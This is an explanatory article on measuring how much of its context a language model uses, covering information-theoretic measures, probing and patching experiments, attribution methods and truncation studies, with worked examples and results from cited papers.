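# How much of its prompt a language model uses when it writes an answer

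## What does it mean for a model to use its context?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by continuing text. It receives a prompt, which may contain a question, documents, a conversation or computer code, and produces its answer one small piece at a time. Its context is all the text before the piece it is about to produce, including the prompt and whatever it has already written. Not all of this text necessarily affects the answer. Given a long document, a model may answer from a single sentence of it, or from what it learned in training without using the document at all. Researchers measure how much of the context a model uses in several ways, and their results can disagree, partly because "use" can mean several different things.

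Tokens are words or parts of words; Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 in a twelve-word German title. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, and it usually has to hold both the prompt and the answer. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, an application with an 8,192-token window that reserves 1,500 tokens for the answer can send at most 6,692. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In a toy example that Jurafsky and Martin restrict to four possible words, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The log-likelihood of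 a piece of text is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, which equals the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Earlier tokens influence later ones through attention. In each layer, the model holds an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text, and attention updates the state at one position with a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the state for "it" may draw mostly on "chicken" and "road". The next-token probabilities come from the state at the last position, so a fact in the prompt has to reach that position before it can affect the answer.

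### What one sentence is worth

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the code. Suppose also that the model gives the answer 4821 a probability of 0.90 with the sentence in place, but only 0.0001 when that sentence is deleted, the same as a blind guess among the 10,000 four-digit codes. Deleting part of a prompt to see what changes is called an ablation. Here, the sentence makes the answer 9,000 times more probable, which raises its log-likelihood by ln(9000), about 9.1 nats or 13.1 bits. Nats use natural logarithms and bits use base 2, so one nat is about 1.44 bits.

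Another prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and asks for the capital of France. The statement is true, relevant and as easy to read as the one about the river, but it raises the probability the model gives "Paris" only from 0.97 to 0.99. This is a gain of 0.02 nats, about 450 times smaller than the gain from the river sentence. The model has stored knowledge of the answer, meaning that it learned the fact in training and can produce it without the prompt. No sentence could have added more than about 0.03 nats, because raising the probability from 0.97 to 1 gains only ln(1/0.97).

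The logarithm does real work in this comparison. A rise from 0.97 to 0.99 and a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0201 both add two percentage points, but the rise from near zero multiplies the probability by 201 and is worth 5.3 nats. Logarithms also bring a complication: longer texts have lower log-likelihoods simply because they contain more tokens. A fair comparison therefore scores the same answer under two contexts, or averages over tokens. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, does the averaging with perplexity, the inverse probability of a text normalised for its length; its logarithm is the average loss per word. On 1.5 million words of the Wall Street Journal, a model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, a model that used one preceding word 170, and a model that used two 109. In bits, the first word of context was worth about 2.5 per predicted word and the next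 one about 0.6 more. (These were three separately built models, so the figures do not show what one model would lose if someone shortened its context.)

Three quantities from information theory turn such comparisons into general measures. Entropy is the uncertainty of a distribution before anyone knows the outcome:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is the average of −log p(y), the surprise at each outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. The four-word toy distribution above has an entropy of 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four words were equally likely. A code drawn at random from 10,000 possible codes has an entropy of 13.3 bits.

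Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one thing, X, reduces the entropy of another, Y, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. If someone picks the river's code at random and writes it into the prompt, the prompt and the code share 13.3 bits of mutual information, because the prompt leaves no uncertainty about the code. The model gained slightly less, 13.1 bits, because it still gave other answers a total probability of 0.10. Mutual information is an average over every code that might have been picked, and it is never negative. The 13.1 bits are for one prompt and one answer, and such a figure can be negative if a misleading sentence lowers the probability of the correct answer. Mutual information also doesn't depend on the model. If the prompt gave the code in a fixed cipher that turns each code into a different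 string, the mutual information would still be 13.3 bits, but a model that could not break the cipher would gain nothing.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Let P be the model's distribution over codes with the river sentence in the prompt and Q its distribution without it. If the model spreads its leftover probability evenly, D(P ‖ Q) is about 8.0 nats. This is less than 9.1 because the average includes the wrong codes, which the sentence made less likely. Swapping the distributions gives a different value, with D(Q ‖ P) only 2.3 nats. KL divergence measures any change in the distribution, including a shift from one wrong code to another that leaves the log-likelihood of the correct answer unchanged. It can therefore show whether a passage made a difference, but it is a poor guide to whether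 the passage helped.

### Four things "use" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model uses a text if somebody supplied it. Even then, the text may not reach the model. Sebastian Raschka points out that some systems silently cut off the oldest tokens when a request exceeds the window, and the river sentence may be among them. In a stronger sense, a model uses a text if a predictor could extract something from it that bears on the answer. That depends on the predictor, as the cipher shows, and the measure called usable information makes the dependence explicit. In a third sense, a model uses a text if the model's internal state contains that information. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one particular thing in the state. In the strongest sense, a model has used a text only if the text changed its output.

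A model's internal states can contain information from the prompt that its answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six language models of 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts came from a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the extra training that turns it into an assistant. The texts included 300 chat messages of at most 25 words, so the models certainly received them whole. Laubrock measured performance with d′, where zero is chance, higher values mean better separation, and negative values mean a tendency to rank the texts the wrong way round. On the chats, a simple classifier working from word frequencies reached 1.73, so the information was in the text. Probes of the models' internal states reached a median of 1.35, so the internal states contained it too. But the models' own answers, after the assistant training and with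 a plain prompt, scored between −0.81 and +0.28.

Two details complicate this result. First, the negative scores mean that the messages did change the output, since properties typical of human writing raised the probability of the answer "AI". Removing a message would probably change the probabilities too, so a model can use its context in the sense that the context changes its output, even if the change isn't towards the correct answer. Second, a probe applied to the average of the raw token representations, before the network had processed anything, reached 1.48. A probe can therefore succeed merely because the representations still contain information about the words, and its success need not mean that the model has identified who wrote them.

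Stored knowledge also makes probe results ambiguous. If a probe detects "Paris" in the model's internal state, the information may have come from the prompt or from training. Laubrock avoided this problem by using chat messages that students had written for the study and never published, so the messages could not have been in any model's training data. The river's code could not have been there either.

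Researchers have to intervene on a model's internal state to learn whether its computation uses what a probe finds. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) looked for an internal signal of how authoritative a source is. A signal fitted on facts about states identified the authoritative cases among facts about countries almost perfectly, and the reverse was also true. Both scored at least 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the same prompts, authority shifted the model's behaviour by 0.065 for states and 0.120 for countries. But when the researchers manipulated the signal directly at each of the model's 28 layers, the largest effect was 0.038. This is evidence against the model using that particular signal, carried over from one subject to another. Some other part of the internal state must carry whatever influence authority had.

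Other interventions do find an effect. *Context Is King* (2026) gave the model Gemma-31B prompts that put the days of the week in either scrambled or ordinary order. It then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another, to replace the state for one day with the state for a different day. The model answered with the day after the copied-in one, according to the order set by the prompt. The answer that fit the other order appeared only at the chance rate, about one time in seven. Here the model had taken something from its context, held it internally and used it to compute the answer. Which of these two patterns appears seems to vary from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could recover a concept's category in all four models it tested, but in one of them, Qwen3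 14B, the directions the probes found had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

The internal and external senses of using context each correspond exactly to a mutual information quantity. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines available information as the mutual information between the model's internal state and the correct answer, and used information as the mutual information between the model's output and the correct answer. Because the output is computed from the internal state, used information cannot exceed available information.

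### Causing an answer and supporting it

Whether a passage supports an answer is a separate question from whether it caused the model to give that answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it helped cause the model to produce it. Corroboration depends only on the source and the statement, so the same sources would corroborate the same words from a different model. Whether a source is contributive also depends on the model, because the test is what the model would have produced without that source. Worledge and colleagues had training documents in mind. Suppose a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If a model trained without a certain document would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", that document contributed.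 If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute under this definition, because the claim is the same.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the prompt, where the test takes far less compute. They delete a passage, run the model again, and record how far the log-likelihood of the original response falls. They point out that this finds misread facts, which a search for supporting passages may miss. When a model misreads a fact in its context, nothing there supports the resulting statement, so the search finds nothing, while deletion identifies the misread fact.

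The river example shows the same thing if the prompt also contains a competing statement, which is text that resembles the evidence but concerns another item, such as "The secret code of the lake is 7350." If the model answers 7350 when asked about the river, the lake sentence caused the answer but doesn't support it. The Paris sentence, by contrast, fully supports the answer in its example but did almost nothing to cause it.

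Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, regard a score near zero for a passage like the Paris sentence as a defect. They give the example of a passage of software documentation that correctly states that a certain command works in one version of a program. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage changes little, and a system that relies on the scores may discard text that a reader would need to check the answer. They distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries, and they want methods to credit the knowledge. That is reasonable for verifying an answer, but a score near zero is correct when the question is how much the prompt changed what the model wrote. An irrelevant passage also scores near zero, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a passage was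 irrelevant or the model already knew what it said.

Repetition also produces misleading zeros. If the river sentence appears in the prompt twice, a leave-one-out test, which removes one passage at a time, would score each copy near zero, because the other copy still supplies the code. Removing both copies lowers the probability to 0.0001. Trinh and colleagues therefore test whether a passage is necessary, meaning that the model answers wrongly when it is removed from the full context, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that the model can answer with that passage and little else. Each copy of the river sentence is sufficient but not necessary.

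## How many bits does the context add to a prediction?

Measuring how many bits context adds in general requires an average over many texts, not just the 13.1 bits from the river sentence. The measure also has to account for the reader's abilities, since an encrypted message doesn't help a model that cannot decrypt it. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that ends "The user's password is". From this, a language model can tell only that a password comes next. Adding the user's hashed password (the scrambled string that a website stores instead of the password itself) before those words makes the mutual information between prompt and password very high, because only a few passwords produce that string and a reader who could try every possible password would find them. But no known efficient program can do this,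 so mutual information is the wrong measure for a reader with limited computing power.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. Choose a family of predictors, V, such as every network that training could produce from one architecture. Each predictor f in the family takes either a context X or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for every outcome Y. Then:

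H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log f[∅](Y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last line is the V-information, or usable information. It is the loss of the best predictor in V without the context minus the loss of the best predictor in V with it, and the two predictors can be different. For the river's code in cipher, the loss without the context is 13.3 bits. If nothing in V can break the cipher, the loss with the context is also 13.3 bits, so the V-information is zero. If V also includes a network that can break it, the V-information is 13.3 bits. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

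Xu and colleagues require the family to allow optional ignorance, which means that for any prediction a member can make, some member makes that same prediction regardless of the input. The best predictor can then always ignore the context, so V-information is never negative. Under Shannon's definition, processing a text cannot make it more informative about something else, but V-information can rise when somebody decrypts a message. For the same reason, a rearranged or shortened prompt could hold more usable information for a model than the original. Unlike Shannon's measure, V-information also depends on direction, since computing a hash from a password is easy but recovering the password from the hash is not.

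A larger family has lower losses with the context and without it, so its V-information could come out higher or lower. (X need not be text, either: *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes work that puts one of a model's own layers in its place.)

Nobody can search a whole family of networks, so researchers train one model without the context and another with it, and compare their losses on text that neither has seen. The result is an estimate, because training may not find the best predictor in either case and the sample is finite. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from the finite sample. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for more complex families.

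### Scores for single examples

V-information is an average over a whole dataset. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for one input x and its correct label y, called pointwise V-information:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) on inputs and their labels produces g′. Fine-tuning the same starting model on the labels alone, with an empty string in place of each input, produces g. The average score over fresh examples estimates the V-information.

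The score for a single example can be negative, which means that the correct label was less probable after the model read the input than before. CoLA, one of the datasets Ethayarajh and colleagues used, labels sentences as acceptable English or not. The sentence "Cynthia chewed." is labeled "not acceptable" and scores −3.5 bits, so reading it made that label about 11 times less probable. The label seems questionable, and the researchers found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences were mislabeled. A model can also answer correctly despite a negative score. For example, if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 without the input and 0.70 with it, the score is −0.44 bits.

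The score depends on both the example and the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" could come from a set of restaurant reviews or a set of film reviews, and would score differently in each because g and g′ would have learned from different data. For the same reason, the average score over part of a dataset isn't the V-information of that part. Measuring that would require training two new models on that part.

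Fine-tuning the largest models twice for every measurement takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fine-tuning with two prompts. One contains a few worked examples, each with an input and a label, followed by the test input. The other contains the same labels with the inputs left blank. The score is the log-probability of the correct label under the first prompt minus its log-probability under the second. It tends to be higher when the model answers correctly. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CoLA, it averaged +1.16 bits for right answers and −7.68 for wrong ones. The score also depends on the choice of worked examples. Scores from different sets of examples had a median correlation of 0.71, but in 23% of cases the correlation was below 0.3.

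GPT-3's accuracy on CoLA was 72%, so these two averages imply an overall average of about −1.3 bits. The prompted score can be negative, unlike true V-information, because it compares one model's predictions with two particular prompts, without a search for the best predictor in either condition. A few confident mistakes are enough to outweigh many small gains.

Such a score also depends on the answer's probability without the context, which is easy to neglect. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) asked language models to state probabilities in words, which works even when a model's provider hides the actual ones. The goal was to estimate the pointwise mutual information of a pair, log P(y | x) − log P(y). In a word-association experiment, 94% of people who saw "shove" answered "push", while "push" made up 0.05% of answers across all the words shown, so the pair's pointwise mutual information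 is 7.5 nats. The models had to estimate both percentages. On two of the three datasets, the base rate, P(y), was the main bottleneck. In the word-association data, ranking the pairs using only the true base rates gives a correlation of 0.86 with the correct ranking. The best prompting methods reached at most 0.78 on any of the datasets.

### One model, with and without context

V-information describes what a kind of model could extract from the context. To measure what one particular model gains, researchers compare its predictions with and without the context. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) did this for translation in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. The correct German translation of "It always welcomes the misguided lamb", for example, depends on what "it" refers to. If the previous sentence was about the Church, which is feminine in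 German, the pronoun has to be "sie".

Their measure, conditional cross-mutual information or CXMI, starts from a source sentence X, its reference translation Y and the surrounding context C:

CXMI(C → Y | X) = H_A(Y | X) − H_C(Y | X, C)

H_A is the average loss on the reference translations for a model that doesn't see the context, and H_C is the average loss for a model that does. CXMI is the difference, H_A − H_C, which over N sentences equals the average of log [q_C(y | x, C) / q_A(y | x)]. The formula allows q_A and q_C to be different models, but any differences in their architecture, training or random seed would also change the result. Fernandes and colleagues therefore use a single model for both terms, and train it with a randomly varying amount of context so that it can translate with or without context.

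Without training on multi-sentence input, a model can predict worse when it is given context. In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024), Mohammed and Niculae tested a model trained only on isolated sentences. When they gave it the five preceding sentences and its own translations of them, its CXMI from English to German was −2.10. The context was correct and relevant, but it made the reference translations far less probable because the model had never seen input in that form. A negative CXMI can therefore mean either that the context was misleading or that its form was unfamiliar to the model.

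Fernandes and colleagues found that, in models that had learned to handle context, the first sentence of context gave the largest gain. Further sentences added less and less, and additional source-language sentences sometimes reduced the score. To check the measure, they compared its scores for single sentences with whether context had turned a wrong choice into a right one in a test of German pronouns. The correlation was about 0.37, so the measure partly reflects context use that people can recognise, but most of its variation has other causes.

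CXMI also has a pointwise form, which is the same log-ratio for one sentence or one word. For the word y_i it is:

log [q(y_i | earlier words, x, C) / q(y_i | earlier words, x)]

The 13.1 bits for the river sentence are a score of this type. In *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), Fernandes, Yin and others used it to find which words need context, without deciding beforehand what to look for. They scored translations of TED talks from English into 14 languages and read through the highest-scoring words. These included pronouns, formal and informal words for "you", verb forms that English doesn't distinguish, terms that should be translated the same way throughout a talk, and words that English leaves out. For example, after a sentence about people who know something, "I don't" needs the verb "know" in Turkish.

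All of these scores require knowing the correct answer. *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that can be computed without it, by measuring how much a set of retrieved documents raises the probability of the *question*, log [p(question | documents) / p(question)]. The score depends on the order of the documents. With 20 documents, the model LLaMA-3-8B answered 52.1% of questions correctly under the highest-scoring order and 46.9% under the lowest. With 30 documents, however, the version of that model trained to follow instructions did slightly worse under the highest-scoring order.

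Liu and colleagues derive the link between score and accuracy by assuming that when the model answers wrongly, the question was no more probable with the documents than without them. This assumption intuitively seems too strong. A model that gives the lake's code when asked about the river has answered wrongly, but it took that answer from the prompt. The score is better read as a practical guide to ordering documents than as a measure of what the model used to answer.

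### Which features of the context carry the information

O'Connor and Andreas used V-information to ask what it is about distant text that helps. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of English Wikipedia. One model predicted each token from up to 512 preceding tokens. Another had 512 more tokens before those. For each kind of damage they then trained a further model, which also had the 512 extra tokens, but in damaged form. The share of usable information that the damage removes, which they call ablated information, is:

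(loss with damaged extra text − loss with intact extra text) / (loss with no extra text − loss with intact extra text)

A value of 0 means the damage removed nothing the model could use, and 1 means the extra text, once damaged, helped the model no more than leaving it out would have. The value was computed separately for the first 256 tokens after the damaged text (mid-range) and for the next 256 (long-range).

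| What happened to the 512 extra tokens | Mid-range loss | Long-range loss |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Three-word groups shuffled across the whole text | 31% | 50% |
| Three-word groups shuffled within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Words shuffled within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Sentences shuffled, each one left intact | 17% | 14% |
| Replaced with the 512 tokens that came before them | 55% | 69% |
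| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |

The order of the sentences mattered little. The order of words within a sentence mattered more, and its effect was larger at long range than at mid-range. Older text from the same article, which usually shares the topic and style, was a poor substitute for the distant text, so the distant text provided more than the topic.

In the body of the paper, shuffling the words within sentences removes 55% of the usable information at long range, and deleting everything except nouns removes 20% at mid-range. The abstract understates these losses, saying that several very destructive changes, including these two, remove less than 15% at both ranges.

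The percentages are also shares of a small amount. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, or roughly 0.06 bits per token. If that is how much long-range context adds, shuffling every word in it removes about 0.05 bits per token.

At long range, models that saw only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the extra text predicted better than models that saw all of it. In theory this should be impossible, since the best predictor in the family could learn to ignore the other words. O'Connor and Andreas suspect overfitting, because perplexity was about 11% worse on new text than on the training text, and deleting words may have left the models less to memorise. When they filled the freed space with nouns and verbs from further back, usable information changed by +0.2% at mid-range and −0.6% at long range, which fits their explanation. Overfitting would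 also mean that the numbers in the table partly reflect how little text the models learned from. The models were small and date from 2021, so it would be a mistake to apply the numbers to a current model.

O'Connor and Andreas's method of retraining models on the altered text has held up better than their numbers. Khandelwal and colleagues had earlier damaged the context given to an already trained model and measured how much its predictions worsened. When O'Connor and Andreas repeated some of their own experiments that way, deleting whole classes of words did serious harm to the predictions of a model that had never trained on such text, although models trained on it had lost little. A model may predict badly after a page of bare nouns simply because such text is unfamiliar, and retraining removes that problem. If the predictions recover after retraining, the information was still in the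 text. If they don't, models of that kind cannot get the information out of what is left.

Which experiment is more useful depends on the question. A company that strips the small words from its prompts to save money sends the shortened prompts to a model that has already been trained, so the harm from unfamiliar input affects its results.

### Correct context against random context

Researchers cannot usually retrain a large commercial model on damaged text, but as a simpler control they can replace the context with something of the same length that cannot help. In their study of translation models, Mohammed and Niculae compared the correct preceding sentences with random tokens from the model's vocabulary. One model read the context and the current sentence as a single sequence. From English to German, its CXMI was +0.014 with the correct context and −0.320 with random tokens. Another model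 processed the context in separate components, and its CXMI was −0.002 in both cases. This second model had the highest BLEU score of all (a measure of overlap with a reference translation). It was apparently ignoring the context, since its score was 23.7 with correct context, with random context and with none.

The first model clearly responds to its context. But almost all of the gap between +0.014 and −0.320 comes from random tokens hurting its predictions rather than correct tokens improving them. A model could pass this test mainly because it handles random tokens badly.

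Real sentences from the wrong document make a fairer comparison, and Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, included them when they tested nine large language models. They measured quality with COMET, a learned score on which higher is better. These are two of their results for English to German, with the simpler of their prompts that include context:

| Context | EuroLLM-9B | Llama-2 7B |
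|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 79.0 |
| Correct preceding sentences | 86.3 | 81.2 |
| Sentences from another document | 85.7 | 79.8 |
| Random tokens | 85.2 | 42.6 |

Llama-2 gained 2.2 points from the correct context and 0.8 from the wrong document. Each context sentence came with its translation, so even irrelevant ones were examples of the kind of output to produce. The other 1.4 points depend on having the right document. The collapse with random tokens was mostly due to the wording of the prompt, because the same model scored 77.9 with a more explicit instruction placed after the context.

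The small difference between results with the right document and with the wrong one is evidence that the models don't use context properly. Mohammed and Niculae describe all the models as robust to random context and draw the same conclusion from that, but it is weaker evidence, because a model could ignore random context and still make full use of a good one.

### Recent models, and what the average hides

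Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied V-information to product listings on Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini make a selection decision about each listing, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict those decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions than before, which is over 40% of the largest increase possible. People who read the same listings gained little or nothing. Because the predictions came from a different model than the decisions, the result establishes that the text predicts what GPT-5-mini will do, but it doesn't identify which words GPT-5-mini relied on.

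*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) studies the no-context baseline by measuring, inside the model, how heavily predictions rely on overall word frequency. Across 200 passages, this reliance started high, fell quickly as coherent text built up, and then levelled off, generally at a lower level in the larger models of a family. The researchers also tested passages that switch partway from one Wikipedia article to an unrelated one, and their controls indicate that the reliance depends on how much the context explains, not on how many tokens it has.

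Most figures of this sort are averages over tokens, so they don't show which tokens the context helped predict. Suppose a sentence adds 13.1 bits to the one token that answers a question and nothing to the other 999 tokens of a text. Its average contribution is about 0.013 bits per token. A sentence that made every token slightly easier to predict could have the same average but would be useless to someone who needs the answer.

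Averaging over tokens also lets gains on some offset losses on others. According to *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the length of the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting, while a smaller share became harder. Perplexity fell steadily throughout, so it did not reveal these losses. Tokens that become harder are also useful for deciding which parts of a long text a model should adapt to. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes a method that makes this choice by comparing each token's probability under the full context and under nearby text only. Performance fell by 3–5% when the researchers counted only the tokens that distant text had helped.

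More context can also change how uncertainty is distributed across tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) examined how uncertain the model OLMo 2 1B was about each next token as its context grew. More tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while uncertainty about the rest fell slowly. These two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty, but the average alone shows only a single gradual decline.

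This may be why average perplexity is a poor guide to how well models understand long texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies that found no correlation between the two across models. It also cites LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on context-sensitive tokens and does correlate with performance on long-context tasks.

An average over all words can obscure a large benefit on a few of them, as with the translation model whose CXMI was +0.014. On ordinary test talks, its BLEU score was 23.3 with the correct context and 23.4 without any. On a separate test of German pronouns that depend on earlier sentences, the context raised its accuracy from 45% to 58%. Such pronouns make up about 0.4% of the words in the talks.

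## How far back must a model read to predict the next word?

Researchers can use a truncation test to measure how much text a model needs to predict a word. They give the model only the last k tokens before the word and raise k until its prediction matches the one it makes from the full context.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, ran this test on an LSTM, a type of network common before today's attention-based models. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a running summary of the text forward. On Wall Street Journal articles, the last 150 tokens were enough to bring the model's perplexity within 1% of its full-context value. On Wikipedia articles it took 250, so the average was about 200. Models of other sizes and with other training settings had different perplexities but needed the same amount of context. (This distance is a different thing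 from effective context length, which concerns how long a prompt can get before a model starts failing at a task.)

Some words require much more or less context than the average to predict. Removing the text before the last 50 tokens made no difference to predicting words that were frequent in the training data, while predicting infrequent words required more than 200 tokens. Determiners such as "the" required only about 10.

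Khandelwal and colleagues also shuffled parts of the context. Shuffling a 20-token stretch made predictions much worse only within the most recent 20 tokens, and shuffling all the words beyond 50 tokens did not make them worse. Replacing those distant words with other text from the training data did, so the LSTM was using which words appeared far back but not their order. Unlike O'Connor and Andreas, Khandelwal and colleagues did not retrain their model on the altered text, so they describe their measured losses as upper bounds.

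### Every context length at once

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, extended truncation to every position in a text and every context length up to a maximum. Their method fills in a table with a row for each position, a column for each context length, and the model's whole next-token distribution in each cell. A single run over a window of text fills many cells, because it gives a prediction after the first token, another after the first two, and so on. Sliding the window along one token at a time completes the table in about one run per token of the document, rather than one per cell. The truncated inputs resemble the model's training data, because developers usually train language models on chunks of text that start at arbitrary points in a document.

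For each cell, the method computes the KL divergence between the predictions from the longest context and the shorter one. A context token's importance is how much adding it to the context reduces this divergence. In one test document, a Harry Potter passage, an owl swoops through a dining room, and a man later explains that his wife is mortally afraid of "birds". As the context grew backwards from "birds", adding the words "owl" and "swoop" caused some of the largest drops in divergence.

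These scores depend on what lies between a token and the prediction. If the river sentence from the first section appears twice, the copy nearer the question gets all the credit, because the model can already predict the code before the context extends back to the farther copy. A leave-one-out test would score both copies near zero.

Cífka and Liutkus tested two sizes of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with contexts of up to 1,023 tokens. Most of the improvement in prediction came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens. GPT-J's loss levelled off between 16 and 64 tokens for most parts of speech, but kept falling for proper nouns. These were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but became easier than common nouns once the model had 162 tokens. This makes sense, because a text may introduce a person once and use the name again pages later.

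### The minimum context length

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, reduced the test to one number per prediction. For a sequence s and the token t that actually comes next, the minimum context length, or MCL, is:

MCL(s | t) = the smallest l for which the model, given only the last l tokens of s, ranks t first and gives it a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up's

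If the river sentence sits 3,000 tokens before the question, the MCL of the code is about 3,000 tokens. The MCL of the last word of "once upon a time" is a few tokens.

They measured MCL with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B. The short documents were news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories from Reddit. The long ones were US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. From each of the six collections they took 10,000 sequences, keeping only those where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently from the full context. They then let the model attend to only the last 32 tokens and revealed the earlier text in steps.

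For 75–80% of sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from the long documents, the model needed at most the last 96 tokens to predict the next word. The true minimum is often lower, because the first two lengths tested on these documents were 32 and 96 tokens. Each doubling of the required length made it roughly three to four times rarer in the long documents and four to six times rarer in the short ones. The pattern also held in seven other languages, computer code, and mathematical and medical text.

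The 75–80% is a share of only the predictions that these models already make correctly and confidently, so the share of all words in a text could be quite different. Tokens are not counted if they have no MCL. These include tokens that the model got wrong because it failed to use a distant fact, and tokens with several good alternatives, where the model was right to be unsure.

MCL also depends only on whether the right token ranks first. Suppose a model gives the right next token a probability of 0.95 from the full context and 0.65 from the last 96 tokens, and in both cases gives the rest to one other token. The right token still leads by 0.30 with the shorter context, so 96 tokens are enough by this definition. But a model that samples from these probabilities would pick the wrong token 35% of the time instead of 5%.

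The second version of the measure, distributionally aware MCL, detects such changes and can be computed without knowing the next token. It is the shortest context whose next-token distribution is within a set Jensen–Shannon distance of the full-context one. This distance is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their mean. In the example above it is about 0.28, which exceeds both limits that Vakilian and colleagues tried, 0.1 and 0.2. They apply the measure after the software's rule for selecting tokens, such as nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set total, usually 90%.

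With LLaMA-3-8B, the stricter requirement changes the result considerably:

| Text | Context allowed | Right token comes first, with a clear lead | Whole distribution is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | Last 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | Last 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | Last 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

In most cases, the earlier text still changed the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, though it rarely changed which token was most probable. I expect the change in probabilities to matter more when a model samples its text, and the change in the top token to matter more when it always picks that token.

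### Finding the exceptions

The same distance can identify predictions that need text from much earlier. Vakilian and colleagues computed it between the prediction from the last 32 tokens and the prediction from the full context, and flagged the sequence if the distance exceeded a threshold. They checked the flags using the actual next token, counting a sequence as long-context if the full text raised that token's log-probability by more than 2 and left it reasonably probable. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector found 80–90% of the long-context sequences and wrongly flagged fewer than 5–10% of the others.

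That sounds better than it is, because long-context sequences are rare. In a more detailed test with Mistral on government reports, the detector found 95.4% of the long-context sequences and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the rest, but only 29.6% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 48 in every 1,000 sequences needed distant text. The detector would catch 46 of those and also flag about 109 that didn't need it. Its overall accuracy was 88.9%, lower than the 95% it would get by never flagging anything. It can help narrow down where distant text might matter, but a single flag is weak evidence that it does.

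Vakilian and colleagues used a more permissive threshold to change how models write. When the detector flags a sequence, their method, TaBoo, further boosts the tokens whose probability rose by more than 0.05 once the model had the full context. They tested it on questions about stories and documents, scoring answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The average score rose by 1.2 to 9.6 points across all 11 combinations of model and dataset. In 10 of the 11, TaBoo also beat an existing method that boosts such tokens everywhere.

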